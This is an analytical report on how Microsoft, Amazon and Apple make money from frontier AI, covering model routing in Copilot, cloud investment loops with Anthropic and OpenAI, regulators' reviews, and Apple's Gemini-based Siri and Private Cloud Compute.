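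Microsoft also wants to avoid relying on any one supplier. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, told investors that the company's products would keep working through a disruption because "every model is substitutable". The Stack saw the MAI launch as a way to avoid replacing a difficult dependence on OpenAI with a similar one on Anthropic. In November 2025, Microsoft had agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Azure. By then, Microsoft had begun to offer Claude in its office assistant. It later worked with Anthropic on Copilot Cowork, an agent that carries out multi-step tasks.

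The three groups of models cost Microsoft different amounts because of its contracts. It has to buy access to Claude, can run OpenAI's models under its license, and owns the MAI models outright. That explains the August memo, reported in The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, in which Microsoft told engineers to default to GPT-5.6 Sol in GitHub Copilot. *Microsoft’s AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI’s* (Ehsan, 2026) argues that each request Microsoft answers with its own model saves the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. Since April, that argument has applied more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Replacing an OpenAI model mainly saves computing power, so it saves money only if the MAI model is cheaper to run.

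MAI models also give Microsoft an alternative when its license to OpenAI's models ends after 2032. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation, in which a new model learns from the answers of an existing one. Distillation would have been quicker but would have left Microsoft dependent on other developers for each new generation of models.

### How Copilot chooses among models

Copilot's "auto" mode sends each task to the model that Microsoft's software rates best on quality, speed and cost. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, 90% of queries used this mode, according to *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026), which reported on the company's call with investors.

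Someone might ask Copilot to add up sales by region, then to explain why one region fell behind and draft a plan for the board. A small MAI model could write the formula for the first request, while a larger model from OpenAI or Anthropic might handle the analysis. Each model needs the same spreadsheet and the conversation so far. Microsoft therefore keeps the context, the memory and the tools for taking actions in a separate layer of software, called a harness. A new model can then take over without the user explaining the task again.

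The savings can be large even if the router makes mistakes. In an example with invented prices, the large model costs 5 cents per request and the small one 1 cent. If 70% of requests go to the small model, the average cost falls to 2.2 cents. If one in ten of those requests fails and has to be sent to the large model too, the average rises only to 2.55 cents. Failures also mean delays or worse answers for the user, and some bad answers go unnoticed.

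Nadella told investors that routing makes models compete for every prompt and keeps customers from being locked in to one developer. It does both, but it also gives Microsoft control over the competition. When a customer leaves Copilot in auto mode, Microsoft chooses the model, and it saves money when it can choose a cheap one of its own. Besanson's model predicts this kind of steering when users aren't paying attention. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published how much of Copilot's work each developer's models do, so outsiders can't easily tell whether its router favors MAI models.

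Being able to choose between models protects some users. GitHub Copilot also offers models from Google, xAI and Moonshot AI, so a programmer who dislikes the results can switch. Programmers are unusually good at judging the results because they can run the code, whereas an office worker may never find out that the summary of a long report was slightly worse.

### The claim to have beaten OpenAI

On October 15, 2026, Microsoft announced that it had finished the first stage of training a much larger model, MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time. That day Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told employees at a meeting that the new model outperformed the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the computing power. Business Insider reported the remarks, and 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026)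 recounts its report in detail.

Suleyman claimed that MAI-Base-2 did better than OpenAI's model, code-named Spud, on tests of how well a model understands and predicts patterns. Both were base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Microsoft had compared the two privately, using technical information about Spud that outsiders don't have, and didn't publish the results. According to Ehsan, it did publish a comparison with an openly available base model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Microsoft put its own training at 4 to 12 times as efficient, though Suleyman gave staff only the higher figure.

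More evidence came on November 22, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that frontier labs report their models' log-perplexity. This is a measure of how well a model predicts text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ]

N is the number of tokens in the test, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower score means better predictions. According to *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026), Suleyman replied the same day, saying that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column below converts the scores into the typical probability a model gave to the correct token, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

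| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's newest models | Below 0.8 | Above 45% |

"In the same ballpark" is a weaker claim than the one Suleyman made in October. The earlier comparison may have used different tests, so both statements can be true, but the public evidence supports near equality with GPT-5.6 rather than a clear win. OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-6 when Suleyman spoke to staff. Using less computing power to match a model is easier when the model is older, because training methods improve for everyone.

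MAI-Base-2 is still a big advance for a company whose best reasoning model in June was medium-sized. Microsoft has shown that it can train a base model close to the frontier on 16,000 chips in under six weeks, but not that it can turn one into a product as good as GPT-6 or Claude. In October, the model was still going through later stages of training, and Microsoft gave no release date.

### Why Copilot did better at work than at home

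Microsoft can put an assistant in front of both office workers and home users. It sells Microsoft 365 Copilot for work as an add-on to subscriptions for Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. It has also put a free Copilot for home users in Windows, the Edge browser and Bing, and since 2024 many new Windows laptops have had a Copilot key.

By July 2026 companies had paid for more than 30 million Copilot seats, twice as many as Microsoft had reported in January. *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (Redmond, 2026) put Microsoft 365 at 470 million paid seats in October. On those figures, about 6% of Microsoft 365 seats had the paid Copilot. The share in October was probably higher, since Copilot was growing quickly and Microsoft hadn't updated its Copilot seat count since July. Nadella reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year.

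Copilot's use at home is harder to measure. In October 2025 Microsoft told investors that its Copilots had more than 150 million monthly users, at work and at home combined. ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users that month, so Copilot was well behind even though Windows runs on more than a billion devices. In Zou's survey, too, far fewer people relied on Copilot than on ChatGPT as their main assistant.

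Copilot ran on OpenAI's models too, so a weaker model can't explain that gap, at least in its early stages. In early 2023 Bing offered GPT-4 for free several weeks before OpenAI gave it to paying ChatGPT users. Microsoft had OpenAI's best model, a lower price and better placement, but most people still chose ChatGPT. They already knew it and could open it in a browser tab. Microsoft also has no phone operating system, so on phones Copilot had to compete as an ordinary app.

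Microsoft has a stronger position in offices because an assistant there needs access to a company's emails, documents and calendars. Copilot can use them under the permissions and security rules the company has already set up in Microsoft 365. A rival has to ask the company's IT department for that access and may be refused. Employers also often choose the assistant for their staff, and two such decisions can add more seats than placing an icon on the taskbar. Britain's National Health Service is giving Copilot to 505,000 staff, and HSBC has committed to 200,000 seats.

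For the same reason, the number of paid seats overstates how many individuals have chosen Copilot. Microsoft now sells it in a package called E7, with security software and tools for managing AI agents. Millions of seats come from E7, and some of the employees who have them may prefer ChatGPT or Claude. The daily figures suggest that many do use Copilot, but Microsoft published only the growth in daily users, not their number.

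Even at work, access to 470 million seats hasn't been enough to sell Copilot. It launched for businesses in November 2023 at $30 per user per month, and more than two and a half years later most customers hadn't bought it. Sales sped up as the product improved. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that Copilot's satisfaction scores had doubled in three quarters, which implies they had been quite low. Access to those seats gave Microsoft time to fix a product that customers might otherwise have dropped.

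### How much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI

At the full price of $30 a month, 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year before any charges for extra use, though large customers usually get discounts. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI alone brought Microsoft $10 billion in the three months to September 2026. That was about 11% of Microsoft's total revenue, and more than it earned from Xbox or from search and advertising.

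Bloomberg's widely quoted estimate is that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the previous fiscal year, which ended in June. Bloomberg based this on a Microsoft filing that gave revenue from OpenAI as $24.1 billion, including revenue-share payments, and on Microsoft's report in April that its AI revenue was running at more than $37 billion a year, up 123% from a year earlier.

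An annual rate takes the revenue of a short period and scales it up to a year, so Bloomberg had to estimate what Microsoft actually earned over twelve months. It assumed steady growth of 123% a year, or about 7% a month. The AI business would then have earned less than $37 billion over the fiscal year, because in the earlier months it was smaller. Bloomberg arrived at $34 billion, and

$24.1 billion ÷ $34 billion ≈ 71%.

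In *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70%*, Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at 65% by dividing by the full $37 billion. If the AI business earned $30 billion, the share would be 80%, and at $40 billion it would be 60%. The larger uncertainty is whether the two figures cover the same things, since OpenAI also pays for ordinary databases and storage, which Microsoft may not count as AI revenue. If $4 billion of the $24.1 billion fell outside Microsoft's definition, OpenAI's share would drop to 59%. It is therefore safer to say that OpenAI accounts for more than half of Microsoft's AI revenue than to say it accounts for 70%.

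The estimate also covers only what OpenAI pays directly. When a hospital buys Copilot and its staff get answers from GPT-5.6, the money counts as coming from the hospital. Much of the remaining 30% therefore also depends on OpenAI's models. The MAI models and Claude can reduce that dependence, but they can't replace OpenAI as a customer for computing power.

Whether the revenue is a weakness depends on what Microsoft could do if it lost it. Zitron argues that much of it is OpenAI's computing bill, and that Microsoft has spent more than $260 billion since the start of 2022 to serve one client. But Microsoft spent that money on its whole cloud, and nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in the last fiscal year came from customers other than frontier developers. As long as computing capacity is short, it could rent the processors OpenAI uses to someone else. It would struggle to find other customers,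 though, if OpenAI cut its spending because demand for AI had fallen everywhere.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI accounted for about $280 billion (45%) of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders. The Stack noted that OpenAI can't easily move all of that work because it has built parts of ChatGPT and its training systems on Azure's software. But it can place new orders elsewhere, and between March and June 2026 all the growth in Microsoft's backlog came from customers other than frontier developers. In October, Nadella told investors that selling a lot of capacity to "like four customers" was "not a business".

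## Amazon: selling computing power to labs it invests in

Amazon trains its own Nova models but earns money from frontier AI mainly through other companies' models. It rents computing power to Anthropic and OpenAI, sells access to their models through AWS, and owns shares in both. Microsoft has similar arrangements with OpenAI, but Amazon has them with two competing labs.

### What Amazon and the labs have promised each other

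Between 2023 and 2025, Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Amazon invested another $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon invested $5 billion of that $20 billion in a later funding round.

Ars Technica's *Anthropic gets $5B investment from Amazon* (2026) cites a report that the further $20 billion depended on commercial milestones. Amazon (2026) states in its quarterly filing that none of the money was available at first, and that Anthropic can draw on more of it each time Amazon reaches a milestone for delivering computing capacity. Anthropic therefore gets access to more of Amazon's money as it gets more Amazon capacity to pay for.

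The OpenAI deal began with a $38 billion cloud contract in November 2025. In February 2026 the two companies expanded the contract by $100 billion over eight years, and Amazon announced it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's investment | $18 billion by June 2026 | $15 billion by March 2026 |
| Further funding | Up to $15 billion, as Amazon delivers capacity | $35 billion, under the conditions below |
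| Spending promised to AWS | At least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036 | $138 billion under the two contracts |
| Capacity on Amazon's Trainium chips | Up to 5 gigawatts | About 2 gigawatts |

Only $15 billion of the $50 billion was firm. Amazon can buy the other $35 billion of shares at any time but must do so only if OpenAI lists in the United States or meets certain milestones. The agreement lapses if Amazon hasn't invested the money by the end of 2028. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the milestone is AGI. Amazon may therefore have taken on the problem of defining AGI, which Microsoft removed from its own agreement shortly afterwards. According to an analysis cited in *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*, the commitment also ends if the cloud partnership does, so OpenAI has a strong reason to stay in the partnership.

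Analysts quoted by GeekWire expect OpenAI to bring AWS roughly $17 billion a year, about 11% of AWS's expected revenue for 2026. That matches $138 billion spread evenly over eight years, but the spending won't be even, because OpenAI's use of Trainium only starts to build up in 2027.

AWS had a backlog of $578 billion in contracted future business in October, according to 鲍. The two labs' commitments total $248 billion, so they could make up as much as 43% of the backlog, or less if the labs have already used some of that computing power. OpenAI accounted for a similar share of Microsoft's backlog at the end of 2025.

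### Why the contracts specify Trainium

Amazon designs its own AI chip, Trainium, to avoid paying Nvidia's margin, as Google does with the TPU. Customers are hard to find because most AI software runs on Nvidia's chips, and adapting it takes skilled engineers. The largest labs have those engineers and buy enough computing power to make the effort worthwhile.

Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips by April 2026. OpenAI turned to Trainium later. Its first contract with AWS was for "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips, as Fortune (2025) reported, but the 2026 expansion covers Trainium3 and Trainium4, which Amazon expects to start delivering in 2027. More than half of the 2.1 million AI chips that Amazon received in the year to March 2026 were Trainium. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside AWS from late 2027, which would put it in more direct competition with Nvidia.

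Both labs have some protection if the chips underperform. Amazon's filing mentions "contractual obligations related to the performance of AWS chips" in each agreement, without giving the terms. Sean adds that Anthropic owes its minimum whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as Amazon delivers the capacity. A late or slow generation of Trainium could therefore delay some of the revenue investors now expect.

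The minimum also understates what Anthropic may spend. OpenAI's extra $100 billion for about 2 gigawatts works out to roughly $6 billion per gigawatt per year. At that rate, 5 gigawatts would cost Anthropic about $31 billion a year, nearly three times its average minimum of $11 billion. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's money also pays for other services.

### Following $5 billion through the loop

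Suppose Amazon buys $5 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends $3 billion of that money on AWS. AWS keeps about 40% of its revenue as operating profit, so providing the service costs about $1.8 billion. New investors then buy shares at twice the price Amazon paid, and Amazon marks up its own shares to match.

| Step | Effect on Amazon's cash | Effect on Amazon's pre-tax profit |
|---|---|---|
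| Amazon buys the shares | −$5.0 billion | None |
| The lab pays its AWS bill | +$3.0 billion | +$3.0 billion |
| AWS pays to provide the service | −$1.8 billion | −$1.8 billion |
| New investors pay double | None | +$5.0 billion |
| Total | −$3.8 billion | +$6.2 billion |

Amazon reports a profit of $6.2 billion even though it has $3.8 billion less cash than before. It also holds shares worth $10 billion. If the shares became worthless, Amazon would write off the $10 billion, and its overall loss would be $3.8 billion. The real cash shortfall would be larger in the early years because Amazon has to build data centers and equip them with chips before a customer pays to use them.

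By March 2026, Amazon valued its Anthropic holdings, which it had bought for $8 billion, at $74.2 billion. In the following quarter, Amazon (2026) reported non-operating income of $53.4 billion, mainly from Anthropic. This income was roughly two-thirds of its pre-tax profit. The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* had already criticized a smaller gain, of $16.8 billion, for flattering first-quarter results. Operating income excludes these gains, but headlines report net income, which includes them. Net income fell in the third quarter mainly because Amazon had booked a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

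Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19 gave Amazon's stake a market price. *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (Combs, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Amazon doesn't disclose its percentage, but estimates cited by Fortune (2026) in June put it in the mid-to-high teens. Rijo reports a 12% cap on the stake, which seems to conflict with those estimates unless the cap excludes some of the shares. The stake would be worth about $225 billion at 15% and $180 billion at 12%. In either case, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would reduce the value of the stake by about as much as AWS earns in a quarter, or more.

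### When supplier financing becomes circular

Suppliers have long financed their customers. When a carmaker lends people money to buy its cars, it isn't inflating its sales as long as the buyers can repay the loans from their wages. The practice becomes dangerous when customers can pay only with the supplier's money. In the late 1990s, Lucent and other telecom equipment makers lent billions to young phone companies and lost much of it when those companies failed. Cen and colleagues warn about inflated values but accept that some loops in the AI industry are signs of health.

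Anthropic can pay for most of its computing with revenue from customers. Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. Since its founding, it had spent only about $10 billion more than it earned, less than Amazon alone had invested. But Mowshowitz also puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, nearly twelve years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate, so Anthropic can meet them only if it keeps growing fast.

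OpenAI's funding is more circular. Amazon's first $15 billion would cover less than a year of OpenAI's average spending on AWS, so most of the money for AWS has to come from OpenAI's customers or other investors. Nvidia, which sells chips for OpenAI's data centers, also invested in the same funding round. If OpenAI's revenue grew more slowly than planned, its suppliers might have to choose between giving it more money and losing sales they had counted on.

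When suppliers buy most of a funding round, they help set the share price that determines the gains on their own earlier investments. This is now less of a concern for Anthropic, because stock market investors put in $81.3 billion at its listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, is more concerned about power than accounting. It argues that "the house always wins", because every lab has to pay a cloud provider whether or not its models succeed. If computing power stays scarce, providers can charge a lot for it, and if models become more efficient, providers' costs fall. This argument describes Amazon's position well if the question is which lab will win, but it's less convincing on whether AI as a whole will pay off. If demand fell sharply, Amazon would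 simultaneously have underused data centers, customers struggling to meet their commitments, and stakes in both labs that were losing value.

### Why Bedrock sells everyone's models

Businesses use Amazon Bedrock to send requests to AI models through their existing AWS accounts. AWS runs most of the models in its own data centers and handles security and billing, and customers can choose a different model for each task. More than 100,000 customers use Claude through Bedrock. *Amazon Q3 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Bedrock processed nearly 17 times as many tokens in the third quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and that Fortune 500 companies spent nearly seven times as much on it. Jassy thinks Bedrock could become as large as EC2, which rents out ordinary computing power and was the foundation of Amazon's cloud business.

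Jassy told investors that within two to three years, six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of customers' work. That would suit Amazon, because when several models are good enough, their developers have to compete on price, and customers care more about where their data is and how easily they can switch. Amazon also earns money from the storage, databases and other services that customers use alongside a model. But if one model became much better than the rest, its developer could demand better terms or persuade customers to buy from it directly. Owning part of Anthropic and OpenAI partly protects Amazon against that.

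Bedrock makes it easy to change models but not necessarily to leave AWS. Amazon and OpenAI are developing what they call a stateful runtime environment, which stores an AI agent's context, past work and access to other software. A company can send a simple request, such as translating a paragraph, to any cloud, but an agent that has handled its invoices for six months is harder to move because the agent's records and permissions are on AWS.

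### Why Amazon still builds Nova

Nova ranks behind the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, as did the previous generation, which Amazon introduced in December 2025. Amazon's choice of other labs' models for its own products also suggests that Nova is behind. Amazon has used Claude in Alexa, and its agreement with OpenAI includes customized models for its customer-facing products, to be used alongside Nova.

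A company that sells other labs' models can still have good reasons to make its own. Amazon keeps the whole price of a Nova request but has to share the revenue from Claude or GPT. A cheap model of its own can take over simple, frequent jobs, as MAI models do for Microsoft, and gives Amazon something to fall back on if a lab raises its prices. Amazon can also give customers more access to a model it owns. Through Nova Forge, launched in December 2025, a company can add its own data to a partly trained Nova model, which labs rarely allow with their best models. That same month, Jassy put the Nova and chip teams under one executive, Peter DeSantis, which should make it easier to design models and chips together.

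These reasons apply even if Nova is not the best model. They also give Amazon an incentive to steer customers toward it, although doing so is less profitable because Amazon also earns money from hosting rival models and owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What Alexa's reach has brought

Amazon counted more than 600 million Alexa devices when it introduced Alexa+, a version of Alexa based on large language models, in February 2025. Alexa+ is free for members of Prime, Amazon's subscription program, so many households could get it without buying or installing anything.

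The clearest results so far come from Amazon's store. Millward reports that more than 400 million customers used Alexa for Shopping in the year to September 2026, and that the number of interactions rose nearly sixfold. The customer count includes people who used it only once in those twelve months, so it can't be compared with Gemini's billion monthly users. It also doesn't measure how many people rely on Alexa for anything beyond shopping.

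The older Alexa may also be partly a disadvantage. People learned to use it for timers, music and light switches, mostly through speakers without a screen, and those habits don't lead naturally to asking it for help with a report. Amazon has no phone operating system, so away from home Alexa has to compete as an ordinary app, as Copilot does.

### What the FTC found in the partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to hand over information about their deals. Its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* a year later, on January 17, 2025. It covers three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Not every partnership included every term, but the staff found that the cloud providers had obtained:

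- substantial equity, and in some cases a share of the developer's revenue;
- rights to be consulted on certain decisions or to exercise some control over them;
- a degree of exclusivity, such as limits on the developer's use of other clouds;
- commitments by the developer to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud;
- access to sensitive technical and business information, as well as to the models themselves.

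The staff were concerned that the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and engineers, make it more expensive for the partner to change clouds, and give the cloud providers information that their competitors lack. The study surveyed contracts and made no finding that anyone had broken the law.

All five commissioners voted to let the FTC's staff publish its report. Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part, objecting to the discussion of possible harm to competition. He warned against rushing to regulate AI, but also wanted the FTC to keep large incumbents from controlling new AI companies. He became FTC chair three days later.

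Some of these concerns have eased since then. Anthropic sells Claude on all three large clouds, and OpenAI is no longer tied to Azure. Switching costs look higher, however, because Anthropic now has a ten-year commitment and has adapted much of its software to Trainium. The concern about information has also grown. Amazon now hosts two direct competitors while training its own models, and it may learn a good deal about both labs' plans from the capacity they order. No public evidence suggests that Amazon has misused such information, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it had.

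### What regulators have done since

No US authority appears to have challenged any of the three partnerships in court. The Justice Department wanted to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic as part of the search case, but dropped the idea in March 2025. The FTC is investigating Microsoft, reportedly including its AI business.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority reviewed all three partnerships as possible mergers and cleared them. In September 2024 it decided that it had no power to investigate Amazon's partnership with Anthropic, because Anthropic was then too small in Britain to meet the legal thresholds. In March 2025 it concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but hadn't gained control.

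Amazon's shares in Anthropic carry no ordinary voting rights. Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) notes that this structure has historically kept such deals out of formal merger review. Merger law is mainly concerned with control, but a cloud provider can influence a lab by deciding when it gets its next gigawatt of computing capacity. Regulating cloud services directly may work better. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether AWS and Azure should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Gatekeeper status would let the Commission regulate how they treat the labs without having to show that they control them.

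## Apple: an operating system that runs on a rival's model

Unlike Amazon, which has a large cloud but no phone operating system, Apple makes the iPhone and its operating system, iOS, which includes Siri. It has no cloud to rent out and no frontier model. In January 2026 Apple counted more than 2.5 billion active devices. Since September, its newer iPhones have offered a version of Siri whose models Apple built with its rival Google.

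### Why the new Siri took two years

In June 2024 Apple announced a version of Siri that could use information from a person's messages and emails and take actions inside apps. In the demonstration, someone asked when their mother's flight would land, and Siri found the flight in an email and looked up the arrival time. Apple advertised these features with the iPhone 16 but postponed them in March 2025.

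Errors compound in requests like this one. Siri has to understand the question, find the right email, pick out the flight number and look up the flight. If each of those four steps works 90% of the time, the whole request works only 66% of the time. Craig Federighi, who runs Apple's software engineering, later said that the first version worked but wasn't reliable enough to release.

Mike Rockwell, who took over Siri in 2025, said Apple "tore [Siri] to the ground" and rebuilt it (Christoffel, 2026, *Apple explains why Siri's major iOS 27 overhaul took so long*). Apple had planned to release the rebuilt Siri's features in March 2026, but problems in testing forced it to consider spreading them over later updates (Bloomberg, 2026, *Apple's Latest Attempt to Launch New Siri Runs Into Snags*). In May Apple agreed to pay $250 million to settle a class action over the delay. Lawyers expect claimants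 to get at least $61 per eligible iPhone (MacRumors, 2026).

### What Apple and Google agreed

Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration on January 12, 2026, in a two-paragraph joint statement that Google (2026) published. The next generation of Apple Foundation Models, which power Apple's AI features, "will be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple said that, after careful evaluation, it had chosen Google's technology as the most capable foundation. The features would keep running on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing requests on servers without storing them.

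The statement contains no price, model size or end date, and it doesn't mention exclusivity. The widely quoted figures come from Bloomberg, which reported in November 2025 that Apple was close to paying about $1 billion a year for a custom Gemini model with 1.2 trillion parameters. The model Apple was then using in the cloud had 150 billion, an eighth as many. Neither company appears to have confirmed the reported price or the size of the custom model.

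### Where a request to Siri goes

In June 2026 Apple introduced five models. It published sizes only for the two that run on its devices.

| Model | Where it runs | Parameters | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion | General text and image tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | 20 billion, with 1 to 4 billion in use at a time | Natural-sounding voices, dictation |
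| AFM 3 Cloud | Apple's servers | Not published | Requests too demanding for the device |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Apple's servers | Not published | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia processors in Google's data centers | Not published | Complex reasoning, tasks that need several tools |

At four bits per parameter, a 20-billion-parameter model would need 10 gigabytes of working memory, and an iPhone 16 has 8. Apple therefore keeps the whole model in the phone's much larger flash storage and loads only the parts a request needs. If those parts total 4 billion parameters, they would take 2 gigabytes. Flash is too slow to load different parts for every word, so the model selects them at the start of a request and repeats the selection only occasionally.

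The question about the flight would go through these steps:

1. The phone turns the speech into text and searches an index of the user's messages, emails and other data.
2. If a model on the phone is good enough for the job, it produces the answer there.
3. If not, the phone looks for a Private Cloud Compute server running software that Apple has approved. It encrypts the question and the relevant details so that only such a server can read them.
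4. The server runs a larger model, sends back the answer and discards the request. The hardest requests go to AFM 3 Cloud Pro in Google's data centers.
5. Siri reads out the answer or, if the user asked for an action, carries it out in the relevant app.

### What Google supplies and what it can't see

Google contributed technology to the models and runs the data centers for the most demanding one. Apple trained the models on Google's TPUs, as it did its 2024 models. Google Cloud says it protects Apple's requests with tools that include security features in Intel's and Nvidia's processors, its own Titan security chip, and open-source software that runs the servers.

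Google shouldn't be able to read the questions, the personal details sent with them or the answers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several protections. The processors keep data encrypted in memory, so the operator of the building can't simply copy it. Apple controls the software, and its devices refuse to send requests to a server running anything else. It records every Google machine it uses in a ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, which makes it harder to slip in a tampered machine. Apple also promises to publish the software so outside researchers can check it. Google can presumably still see how many servers Apple uses and how busy they are.

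The design is unusually strong, but it has to withstand an operator with physical access to the machines. In October 2025, the TEE.fail attack showed that someone with such access could extract secret keys from Intel's protected environment using equipment that cost less than $1,000. Apple says it doesn't rely on the processors' protections alone. It also said in June that it would phase in the full set of safeguards on Google Cloud during the summer test period, so the earliest testers had less protection than the full design provides.

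Private Cloud Compute also limits what both companies can learn from Siri's users. Apple doesn't train its models on people's private data or their interactions with Siri. Google is paid for its technology but can't read iPhone users' requests, which might have helped it improve Gemini.

### How much of Gemini is in Siri

Apple has changed what it emphasizes when describing its models. In January it said they would be "based on" Gemini, but in June it called them "custom-built in collaboration with Google". Federighi told reporters that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). He added that Siri doesn't use the Gemini app's code or Google Search.

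Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, gave the most specific account. He said Apple had trained its models on proprietary data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models", according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). This is distillation, which Microsoft avoided with MAI-Thinking-1.

Subramanya was describing the four models built for Apple's own chips. It's less clear how Apple made AFM 3 Cloud Pro, the one that runs in Google's data centers. Apple says all its models shared "a common initial foundation", but it hasn't said whether Google supplied it. Federighi's statement rules out the standard Gemini models, but not a version that Google made only for Apple. Cloud Pro could therefore be the 1.2-trillion-parameter model that Bloomberg described, or a model Apple trained largely by itself.

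Apple has published tests only against its own earlier models, so the results don't show how its models compare with Gemini 4, GPT-6 or Claude. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to its 2025 predecessor on 64.7% of text prompts, preferred the older model on 8.7%, and rated the rest as ties. The smallest model on the phone improved less, winning 45.6% to 23.3%. Cloud Pro raised overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly 10% over AFM 3 Cloud. These results show a big improvement on a weak starting point.

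### What iOS 27 offers, and which assistants it lets in

Apple released its new assistant, Siri AI, with iOS 27 on September 14, 2026. It launched as a beta in English, with five other languages due in October, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Confirms iOS 27 Release Date* (2026). Siri AI can draw on a user's messages, emails and photos, respond to what is on the screen and take actions in apps. It also has its own app, where users can type questions and return to earlier conversations. According to Apple's release notes in 9to5Mac's *iOS 27*, it needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so many of Apple's 2.5 billion devices can't run it. Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026) found in early testing that it could answer complex questions, which the old Siri rarely managed.

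ChatGPT has been available through Siri since late 2024. Bloomberg reported that year that Apple wasn't paying OpenAI, because Apple considered access to its users worth at least as much as money. In the test version of iOS 27, Siri was the default and ChatGPT was the only alternative. To switch, users had to press and hold the text field in the Siri app, tap "Ask…" and choose ChatGPT from a menu, as Mendes (2026) showed in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. Few people are likely to find an option hidden behind a long press, and even participants in the Bing experiment who got help with the settings rarely switched.

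Apple appears to have planned a wider choice of AI models. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Apple to Open Siri to Rival AI Assistants in Strategy Shift* reported that iOS 27 would let other assistants connect to Siri as ChatGPT does. In May, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* reported a similar plan for writing and image tools. MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) reported that when iOS 27 came out, a researcher known as pdfu found unpublished code for a mechanism called Model Delegation, which would let Claude appear in Siri as ChatGPT does.

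The code shows only that Apple has prepared for other assistants, since companies often release features late or never. Apple doesn't appear to have announced a second outside assistant for Siri since then. It has been more open with app makers. According to Apple's *What's new in AI & machine learning*, apps can use Claude, Gemini or another compatible model through the same programming tools they use for Apple's own models. A recipe app could rely on Claude for its suggestions, but someone who asks Siri for dinner ideas will still get an answer from Apple's models unless they choose ChatGPT.

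### Whether Apple rents cheaply or depends on a rival

The agreement can be read as Apple using its hold on users to get a good model cheaply. If Bloomberg's figure of $1 billion is right, Apple pays Google about 0.2% of its own annual revenue. Apple's capital spending was also low, at about $9 billion in the last fiscal year. Amazon's forecast for 2026 is about 24 times as high, Alphabet's 22 times, Microsoft's 19 times and Meta's at least 15 times. These multiples somewhat overstate the gap, because Google pays to build the data centers for AFM 3 Cloud Pro, and Apple's payments for using them count as running costs. Even so, no plausible rental bill would bring Apple's spending close to that of the others.

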